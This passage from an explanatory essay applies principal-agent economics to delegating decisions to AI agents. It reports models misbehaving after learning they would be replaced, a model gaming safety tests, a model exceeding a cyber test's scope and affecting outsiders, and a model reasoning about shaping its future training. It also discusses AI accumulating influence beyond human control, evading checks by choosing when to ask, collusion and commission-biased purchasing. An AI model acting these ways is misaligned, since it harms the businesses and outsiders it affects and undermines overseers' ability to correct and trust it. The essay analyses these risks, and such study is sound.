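Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits these data best. Users have formal authority because they can still stop the agent, reject its plan or refuse a command. In practice, the agent makes most of the detailed decisions, while people keep more of the choices about what to do. The model also predicts that busy bosses interfere less, and testers who had already answered 50 requests caught fewer dangerous commands. But they may have been bored rather than busy, and the model doesn't cover boredom.

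The data also fit the idea that people delegate more when results are cheaper to check. Once an automated check could stop most dangerous commands very cheaply, Anthropic let its agents act without asking. People still approved messages to colleagues and changes to live systems by hand, where a mistake is harder to undo.

Usage data give less support to the laboratory finding that people will pay to stay in charge. Most Claude Code users had turned off at least some approval requests before Anthropic changed the default. Perhaps developers care about deciding what to build but not about approving commands. People who dislike giving up control may also avoid the product, and its logs would then not include them.

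The models also assume that the principal sets the limits. Many Claude Code users work within limits that Anthropic set, so the vendor acts as a second principal with its own interests. A vendor that earns more when agents do more work has a reason to set permissive defaults, even if it also loses customers when an agent deletes their data.

None of these studies measures bias, so they can't test the predictions that better-aligned agents get more discretion and that agents slant their plans to get them approved. A passed test doesn't show that the company was better off. Nearly all the figures describe individual developers or AI companies, while the theory is mostly about how an ordinary firm divides decisions among its staff.

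The slow switch at large companies could help with some of this. Administrators can turn on automatic checking at different times, just as the firms in the hiring study did with their job test. A researcher with access to the records could compare companies that had switched with those that hadn't yet, to see whether staff at the first group made better use of the time they no longer spent approving commands.

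## Where does the comparison between an AI and an employee fail?

Most economic models of delegation are about people who want a wage, can quit and don't want to lose their jobs. An AI agent may differ on all three points, so a prediction that holds for an employee could fail for an AI. In 2019 and 2020, economists and AI safety researchers argued about how much these differences matter, because some of them feared that more capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe.

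### Are smarter subordinates more dangerous?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how delegation to AI might go wrong gradually. In his scenario, people hand more and more work to AI systems that are very good at reaching measurable goals, such as higher profits or fewer complaints to the police. Over time, these measures drift away from what people wanted. Some systems also come to seek influence, and eventually people can no longer change course.

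The economist Robin Hanson thought the fear that smarter AI agents would cause much larger losses clashed with what economists know about subordinates. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson 2019) explains that a subordinate whose work is hard to observe may earn more than it takes to hire him, and economists call the extra an agency rent. Hanson expected rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work. Suppose a shop loses a tenth of what its AI agents produce. If their output rises from $10,000 to $100,000 a month, the loss rises from $1,000 to $10,000, but the shop keeps $90,000 instead of $9,000. The shop ends up worse off only if losses grow much faster than output, and Hanson knew of no research that found this for smarter subordinates. Economists usually assume that subordinates are perfectly rational, and the rents in their models are still modest. Hanson also gave the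 example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020, after consulting several economists, that the principal in these models is usually perfectly rational too. She knows everything the subordinate could do, even if she can't see what he does. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the subordinate. Hanson answered that human bosses are often unaware of what their staff could do, and that economists would have had good reason to study this if it explained a large share of real losses. That is a good point about ordinary firms, but no firm has yet employed people as far ahead of their managers as some researchers expect AI to be.

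A model of an unaware principal might not settle much. If an economist assumes that the principal has overlooked a disastrous action that suits the subordinate, the disaster follows almost immediately from that assumption. People disagree about whether she will overlook the action, and the model can't help resolve this because it assumes that she does.

Carlier and Davidson also warned that results in this field often change when one assumption does. For example, having a veto can hurt a manager who sees only the assistant's proposal, but not one who also reads the file behind it. Hanson called this a complaint one could make about any theory, and said that those who think AI is a special case need to argue for it. He is right that every theory simplifies, but each result still needs checking to see whether it holds for software as well as for people.

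One damaging objection is that rents measure the wrong thing. Christiano didn't expect AI systems to earn unusually high rents. He said they could earn ordinary ones, accumulate wealth and influence, and later use these in ways people wouldn't like. Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 percent a year while people's grows by 3 percent. After about 70 years, AI systems would own half of all wealth, although people would be nearly eight times as rich as before and would never have lost much on any one task.

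For now, the shop keeps whatever its AI agent earns. Competition should also hold rents down, since copying a good AI agent is much easier than training another good employee. There is some historical support for Hanson's view too. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, noted that people have relied increasingly on measurable targets since the industrial revolution, and life has generally improved.

Hanson's example of the young monarch is less reassuring than he intended. Clever advisers may run the kingdom well, but the child is safe only as long as courts, guards and rival advisers restrain them, and guards have sometimes killed the kings they protected. Carlier and Davidson suggested that such cases might match the worst AI scenarios more closely than anything in the economics of delegation.

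### Wages, quitting and dismissal

An employer has to offer an employee at least as much as he could get elsewhere. This condition doesn't apply to an AI agent, which can't leave for a better offer. That favors more delegation, because the employer pays only for the software and nothing extra for dull or unpleasant work.

But an employee's option to quit can also protect the shop. If the manager tells her assistant to reject valid claims, he may resign and tell the owner why. An AI agent might refuse the instruction, but the shop can't count on it to resign in protest.

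An AI also lacks the fear of dismissal or a lawsuit, which is a reason to delegate less to it. A human assistant who steals can lose his job, his reputation and his savings. The difference matters less for the largest losses, since hardly any assistant could repay $1 million either. Hadfield and Koh discuss making AI agents legal persons, as companies are, with assets that a court could seize. Somebody would first have to set up a register of agents, so that a customer could tell which one had broken an agreement, and keep records that the agents couldn't erase or falsify. Even then, losing the assets would deter an agent only if it cared about keeping them.

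Threats that keep employees honest could also backfire with AI agents and make them less honest. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulations in which models misbehaved after learning that their company was about to replace them.

### Enforcing limits and learning preferences

Most models of delegation assume that a court will enforce whatever the two sides agree. A shop enforces many of its AI agent's limits with software instead, which is quicker and usually more reliable. If the payment system rejects refunds above $90, the shop doesn't need a court to enforce that limit. The shop therefore has reason to delegate more wherever it can build the limit into software.

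The advantage disappears if the agent can get around the limit. Carlier and Davidson argued that people would then soon stop using AI, so we can expect contracts to be enforceable wherever people still use it. This assumes that people would notice in time and would be able to stop. Neither is certain, especially if the agent is good at hiding what it did or the shop has no one left who can do the work.

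The models also usually assume that the principal knows what her subordinate wants. As the refund example showed, uncertainty about bias is a reason to delegate less, and an AI agent's preferences can be harder to guess than a person's. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin. A manager who catches her assistant padding his expenses can at least draw on a lifetime's experience of people to guess what else he might lie about.

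Tests are limited evidence of how an AI will behave. OpenAI found that a model can recognize a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that following them will earn a reward. The result, good or bad, may therefore depend on whether the model guessed correctly what the test rewards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers still have no agreed way to tell whether stronger AI systems would try to escape human control.

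Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest watching how willingly an AI system asks for human input. If the refund agent wants what the manager wants, it loses nothing when she decides. If it prefers to pay $30 more, it loses something each time she decides, so it has a reason to ask less often. But an agent could ask about all the cases where they agree and decide the others without asking, so the manager would have to check what it asks about as well as how often.

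### Copies that share a flaw

Organizations often protect themselves by asking a second person to check a decision. This works because two people seldom miss the same problems, but two copies of the same model may. Suppose the shop has reviewers check its supplier contracts before it signs them, and each reviewer misses 10 percent of the bad ones. The table shows the share of bad contracts that every reviewer misses.

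| | One reviewer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers make unrelated mistakes | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Half of each reviewer's misses are shared by all | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All misses are shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the second reviewer is useful, but the third adds almost nothing. A shop that assumed its three AI reviewers were independent would expect to miss one in 1,000 bad contracts but would actually miss one in 20.

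Shared flaws also make bad years worse. Suppose 100 shops each have a 1 percent chance a year of a disastrous refund error. If the errors are unrelated, six or more shops will make one in the same year only about once in 2,000 years. If all the shops use the same model and a flaw in it causes the errors, all 100 will make one at the same time about once a century. The average is one shop a year in both cases, but a bank that lends to these shops could survive the first case much more easily.

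Hadfield and Koh apply the same reasoning to markets. If millions of people let AI agents shop for them, unrelated mistakes should mostly cancel out and prices will still reflect what people want, but prices may be misleading if the agents all lean toward the same marketplace. Hadfield and Koh also mention the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse, but the crash illustrates speed better than shared flaws, because the study they cite emphasizes that automated traders could bear less risk than traditional ones.

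Copies may also find it easy to work together against the principal. Hanson listed easier coordination among subordinates as one factor that makes delegation harder. In repeated pricing games, independent algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh cite similar evidence from German gas stations. But an AI reviewer has no profits to share with the agent it checks, so it may have less reason to collude. The reviewer in Vaid's experiments showed no sign of collusion.

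Copying also has advantages. A company with 50 managers has to get to know each of them, while most of what it learns about one copy of an AI applies to the others, and one correction can fix them all. Shared flaws are a reason to delegate less when a single mistake could be disastrous or when copies check one another. For small decisions that the company can easily reverse, copying may be a reason to delegate more.

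Copies of an AI can also pass on what they learn almost instantly, which people can't do. Hadfield and Koh think this could let firms grow much larger, because slow communication is one limit on their size. Such fast sharing would also weaken Jensen and Meckling's argument for moving decisions to whoever knows the local facts. If an agent in one warehouse can send everything it knows to headquarters, it matters less where the decision is made.

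### The vase in the way

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the people who designed the reward didn't account for vases. A person paid for each box would walk around the vase.

The employee's contract doesn't mention vases either, but it includes terms that nobody wrote down. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. If she isn't sure what her employer may reasonably expect, she can ask other people, and in a serious dispute a court can decide. Shared norms and legal institutions fill the gaps in the contract, so people can safely sign incomplete ones.

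Teaching the robot never to break things wouldn't solve the problem, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment for people who are badly injured, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that listing the right answer for every case is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and give that prediction weight when choosing what to do, much as guilt works in people.

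Since 2018, language models have made it easier to build an AI that understands the unstated limits on a task. A current model can readily explain why one should walk around a vase and when one shouldn't bother, but it may not act on that knowledge. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release. A human tester would probably have understood that outsiders were off limits, even without being told.

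An employee learns what matters to his boss through training, office life and conversation, and she can ask him whether he understands why something matters. An AI agent has no such history, and talking to it may not change how it behaves later. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the principal write down her rules, her values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. In the paper's example, an AI secretary answers dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. She can't read every reply, but she can state in advance that unpublished results are confidential and that anything from a journalist comes to her.

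Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would expect that list to have gaps. Baum and colleagues partly address this by having the principal inspect what happened and revise the list after each round of work. That should work well for a mistake like an awkward email, but not for one that nobody can undo. The missing norms are therefore a reason to delegate less in unfamiliar situations, even to an agent with an excellent record in familiar ones.

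### Borrowing from organization theory

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, also borrows the "zone of indifference" from the study of human organizations. This is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. An AI agent's safety training and instructions set its zone, so it may carry out an order that breaks no rule but that a thoughtful person would question.

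An AI agent's failure to question a strange order becomes more dangerous when agents pass work to one another. Suppose the order goes through five employees, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of questioning it. It gets through unquestioned about 3 percent of the time. If it goes through five copies of an AI agent that all react the same way, it gets through unquestioned 50 percent of the time. The paper recommends building agents that notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and check with a person.

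Another borrowed idea is the "authority gradient", a term from aviation. A junior pilot may see the captain's mistake but say nothing because the captain is so much more senior. An AI agent may also fail to object, but probably because its training rewarded agreeing with people, not because it fears a superior. The remedy may therefore have to be different, since encouragement can help a nervous pilot speak up, but an agreeable AI agent asked for objections may give some whether or not anything is wrong.

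Coase's question about when a firm should do work itself carries over to AI more easily. Suppose an assistant costs $5 per decision and an AI agent costs 5 cents. If each needs $1 of checking, the agent is much cheaper. But if a critical decision needs $20 of checking when the agent makes it and $5 when the assistant does, the assistant is cheaper. *Intelligent AI Delegation* makes the same point without numbers and concludes that people may remain the better choice for some high-stakes work. That could change if checking AI becomes cheaper.

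### Do AI systems have interests of their own?

Economists usually assume that a subordinate's interests differ from the principal's. Baum and colleagues think that the vocabulary of delegation transfers well to AI but that this assumption doesn't. In their view, an AI agent may have picked up tendencies in training that conflict with what the principal wants, but it isn't pursuing interests of its own. Rauba and colleagues disagree, arguing that AI agents do acquire goals, such as avoiding replacement, and have information their principals can't see, so economists' models of conflicting interests apply directly.

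For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether the agent has goals of its own. If an agent pays $10 too much on every refund, the best refund cap is the same whether the agent wants customers to have the money or is just repeating a habit. The difference matters much more if the agent adjusts its behavior to get around the manager's checks, as in the earlier example of biased advice.

Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose as consistently as the consumers in economics textbooks, and others that cast doubt on whether models have stable preferences at all. If a preference changes from one conversation to the next, it adds to the manager's losses as a random error would, but the agent can't pursue it for months.

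Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found signs of more strategic behavior in the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its later training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it considered that misbehaving now could make misbehavior more likely in future. Nobody had prompted this, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

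So far, GLM-5.3 seems to have been protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals for later. An employee on probation can do this too, but his employer isn't trying to rewrite his preferences meanwhile. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of attempts to work out what training would reward. If so, it could develop without the model having anything like a human interest in its own future. They came across the reasoning while reading transcripts, so their examples can't establish how often it happens in ordinary work.

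Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment across a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. Misalignment means that a model's goals or behavior conflict with what people intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions.

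Employers seldom rely on their staff being unable to do harm. An experienced accountant knows how to steal, and his employer trusts him because he has had many chances to and hasn't. If limited ability is the main reason an AI agent is safe, that reason gets weaker as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, finds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as well.

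In the refund example, a more competent assistant could have a larger bias and still be worth delegating to, assuming he couldn't get around the refund cap. A better AI agent may make fewer mistakes with refunds but also be better at getting around its limits. The shop might then be right to raise the agent's refund cap after an upgrade while cutting off its access to everything outside the refund system.

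## Who gains and who pays when an AI is given more autonomy?

The manager who decides how much to delegate to an AI agent shares the gains and losses with other people, including the shop's staff, the company that sells the agent, the owners of the websites where it works, and strangers who never agreed to anything. Most of the examples so far were simpler, because the manager who made that decision also bore the losses from mistakes.

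### Workers who pass their work to an AI

An employee can often give a task to an AI without asking his employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model how he decides. He chooses the probability *d* of giving the task to the AI and the effort *s* he puts into checking the result. If he finds an error, he redoes the task himself. The chance that the task ends up right is

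(1 − *d*)*w* + *d*[*a* + (1 − *a*)φ(*s*)*w*],

where *w* and *a* are the chances that the worker and the AI get it right on their own, and φ(*s*) is the share of the AI's errors that his checking finds. The worker weighs success against his effort. His employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the cost of that effort, so the employer would often like him to check more than he does.

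In their main example, the worker is right 75 percent of the time. If we read their units as dollars, success is worth $8 to him and $14 to his employer, while failure costs him $6 and his employer $12. The employer also bears 30 percent of his effort cost. A quick worker might need only $1 of effort for the task but be unable to spot any of the AI's mistakes.

| AI is right | Who does the task | Worker's gain | Employer's gain |
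|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Worker | $3.50 | $7.20 |
| 70% | AI, unchecked | $3.80 | $6.20 |
| 75% | AI, unchecked | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| 90% | AI, unchecked | $6.60 | $11.40 |

The worker hands the task over once the AI is right more than about 68 percent of the time, because saving $1 of effort is then worth a slightly higher risk of failure to him. Until the AI is right about 74 percent of the time, his employer is worse off than if he had done the task himself. Improving the AI from 65 to 70 percent therefore costs the employer $1 a task, even though the worker knows exactly how good the AI is and acts sensibly.

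A small difference in checking skill can also change whether a worker uses the AI. In the example, a worker who puts *s* dollars' worth of effort into checking a task finds a share φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*) of the AI's errors, where α is his skill at checking. If the AI is right 65 percent of the time, a worker with a skill of 0.35 does every task himself, and his employer gains $7.20. A worker with a skill of 0.36 gives every task to the AI and puts 76 cents' worth of effort into checking each one, which finds 35 percent of the errors. His employer gains only $7.05, although he is the better checker. A worker with a skill of 1 finds 61 percent of the errors, and his employer gains $8.78.

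The switch is sudden because the worker's payoff is linear in *d*, so he does best by delegating either always or never. A whole department would probably change more gradually, since Huang and colleagues find that the boundaries become less sharp when tasks differ in difficulty. They also find that a tight time limit can lead people who would have done the work themselves to delegate it without checking the result.

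A bigger bonus is an expensive remedy. To get the worker in the table to do the task himself when the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the employer would have to raise his reward for success by at least $6. The employer would pay this three times out of four, an average of $4.50 per task, to gain $1, though it might recover some of the cost by lowering his salary. In the model, rewarding checking works better for workers who are moderately good at it, but the employer has to be able to see whether they checked. The basic model assumes that the employer sees only results. If the shop's software records whether the assistant opened the customer's file, the problem should be smaller.

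There is little evidence yet on how often this happens. Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician who read X-rays, and count a case as a success if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 of 38 cases alone and 15 with the AI's help, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI alone succeeded in 14. Huang and colleagues also dropped the cases that the AI got right and the clinician got wrong, which makes the AI look less useful.

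### AI agents that serve more than one principal

An AI agent may serve the goals of developers, platforms and advertisers alongside its user's. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call these parties "shadow principals". They expect the problem to grow if AI agents browse the web for people, because companies may then move advertising money from websites into AI development.

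Suppose the shop's AI agent can buy boxes from one supplier for $10,000 or the same boxes from another for $10,300, and the second supplier pays the agent's developer a $200 commission. If the agent picks the second, the shop loses $300 and the developer gains $200. A manager who compared the two offers would notice, but if the agent orders without approval, she may see only the invoice. The developer gains from the agent's autonomy at the shop's expense. Making the agent more competent wouldn't help, because the bias is a business decision, not a mistake. Stocker and Lehr also point out that the better an agent serves its user, the more she trusts it, and the more she can lose if it later stops serving her.

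The seller of an AI agent may want the agent to have more autonomy than the buyer does, even if nobody pays the seller a commission. Suppose customers return 1,000 electrical appliances a month to a shop, which must decide which are safe to resell. Each decision left to the agent saves the shop $2 after the seller's fee and earns the seller 40 cents in profit. The shop's expected loss from the agent's mistakes rises evenly from nothing for the easiest appliance to $4 for the hardest. The shop should therefore leave the 500 easiest to the agent, for a net gain of $500 a month, while the seller earns $200. If the agent decided all 1,000, the seller would earn $400 and the shop would gain nothing.

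The shop would refuse that arrangement, but it might not notice a smaller increase in the agent's autonomy. If the seller's default settings let the agent decide 600 cases, the shop would lose only $20 a month and the seller would gain $40. A shop that depends on one supplier would find it hard to refuse even a large increase.

Sellers don't always want their AI agents to have more autonomy. A seller that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when its agent acts but still has to pay for the computing, so it may prefer the agent to do less. A seller that has to compensate customers for its agent's mistakes also has reason to be careful about giving it more autonomy.

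### Who may let an AI agent into an account?

AI agents often work on websites that belong to somebody else. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon sued to stop this. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant broke its terms of service and sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. A judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed.

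On August 4, a federal appeals court threw out the order. The court held that Amazon would probably lose under the anti-hacking laws it relied on, because the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left that ruling in place in September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

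The ruling is preliminary, and Amazon can still try other claims, such as breach of its terms of service. The ruling also depends on how the assistant works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity and gets instructions back, so it can't act entirely on its own. Cooley notes that the court might treat a more autonomous agent differently. Developers may therefore have a legal reason to limit autonomy, even when customers want more.

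Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who ought to control this kind of access. In their model, a user, an AI company and a platform each invest before they know how they will divide the gains. The user sets up her instructions, the AI company adapts its agent to the site, and the platform works on things like fraud prevention. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. The AI company's share is

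(2*G* + *UA* + *AP* − 2*UP*)/6,

where *G* is what all three produce together, *UA* is what the user and the AI company can produce without the platform, and *AP* and *UP* are what the other two pairs can produce.

Suppose *G* is $12, *UP* is $6 and *AP* is $3. If the platform may refuse AI agents, *UA* is zero. If the user has the right to authorize an AI agent, *UA* is $3, because she and the AI company can produce that much without the platform's cooperation.

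| Who controls access | User | AI company | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $4.00 | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| User | $4.50 | $3.00 | $4.50 |

Besides moving $1 to the platform, the platform's veto can reduce investment. Suppose the AI company could spend $1.10 on an improvement that raises *G* by $3 and, if users control access, *UA* by $1.20. The company would get back $1.00 if the platform controls access and $1.20 if users do, so it would make the improvement only if users control access. Zhang and Xu conclude that a platform veto discourages users and AI companies from investing.

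Giving users control doesn't solve the safety problem. In the model, the AI company receives only a third of the benefit of making its agent less harmful, so it wouldn't spend $150 to prevent $300 of harm. Zhang and Xu therefore propose certified delegation. A platform would have to admit any agent that meets set standards, such as letting the user withdraw permission and keeping records others can audit, but could still refuse agents that fall short.

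The proposal is reasonable, but the model supports it less strongly than it seems to. The AI company gets the same third when the platform controls access, so the basic model gives no reason to think a veto makes agents safer. Zhang and Xu also assume that a single kind of investment makes an agent both safer and more productive, so any rule that forces the company to invest in safety also raises productivity. Their simulations favor certification, but the reported welfare totals don't match the paper's formulas. Zhang and Xu also warn that a platform with unreviewed control over standards could use them to keep competitors out.

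### Harm to people who had no say

Some of the people affected by an AI agent never agreed to its use. Zhang and Xu give the example of messaging apps. An agent that summarizes a user's group chats also reads what her friends wrote, though only she gave it permission.

The example of the returned appliances shows how this affects how much is delegated. A faulty kettle may burn the apartment next door as well as the buyer's kitchen. Suppose the expected loss to neighbors also rises evenly, from $0 for the easiest appliance to $4 for the hardest.

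| Decisions left to the AI agent | Shop | Seller | Neighbors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $420 | $120 | −$180 | $360 |
| 500 | $500 | $200 | −$500 | $200 |
| 600 | $480 | $240 | −$720 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $0 | $400 | −$2,000 | −$1,600 |

The shop leaves 500 decisions to the agent because it ignores the neighbors, although 300 gives the highest total. The extra 200 decisions earn the shop another $80 and cost the neighbors $320. If the shop had to compensate them in full, it would leave only 250 decisions to the agent. But compensation works only if the neighbors can prove which shop sold the kettle and the shop can afford to pay. A manager who can blame the AI agent has even less reason to be careful.

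The claim that the shop will leave 500 decisions to the agent is a prediction, and it could be wrong if the manager cares about the neighbors. The claim that the shop should leave only 300 is a moral one, because it treats a dollar lost by a neighbor as equal to a dollar gained by the shop. Someone who thinks a shop may not endanger strangers to save on staff would want a lower number, whatever the total gain or loss. The same distinction applies to Huang and colleagues' model, where a worker's quality means his value to his employer, so a worker whose "quality" falls may himself be better off.

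Delegation can also benefit outsiders, in which case firms may delegate too little. In the chip-trading experiment described earlier, much of the gain from letting an AI trade went to other players.

### Competition and reputation

Competition could push the shop to leave even more decisions to its AI agent than the 500 it prefers. Suppose the shop has one rival in the same position. If either shop leaves 800 decisions to its agent, its gain from delegation falls from $500 to $320, but its resold goods go on sale sooner. If the other shop still leaves only 500, the faster shop takes $300 of profit from the slower one.

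The faster shop then makes $620 and the slower one $200. Each shop does better by choosing 800 whatever the other does, so each ends up with $320 instead of $500. The French firms that gave their managers more discretion when facing more competition may have been under similar pressure, but they may also have been choosing what suited them best.

The main counterargument is that careless firms lose customers. If a shop that leaves 800 decisions to its agent also loses more than $120 a month because people hear about its faulty kettles, both shops will go back to leaving it 500. Business customers can also ask for safeguards before they buy.

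Reputation works best when customers can tell who caused the harm and can take their business elsewhere. It protects the neighbors less, because they may never have bought anything from the shop. The shops might welcome a rule limiting both to 500 decisions, since each would make $180 more than if both chose 800. But they would have no reason to ask for a limit of 300.
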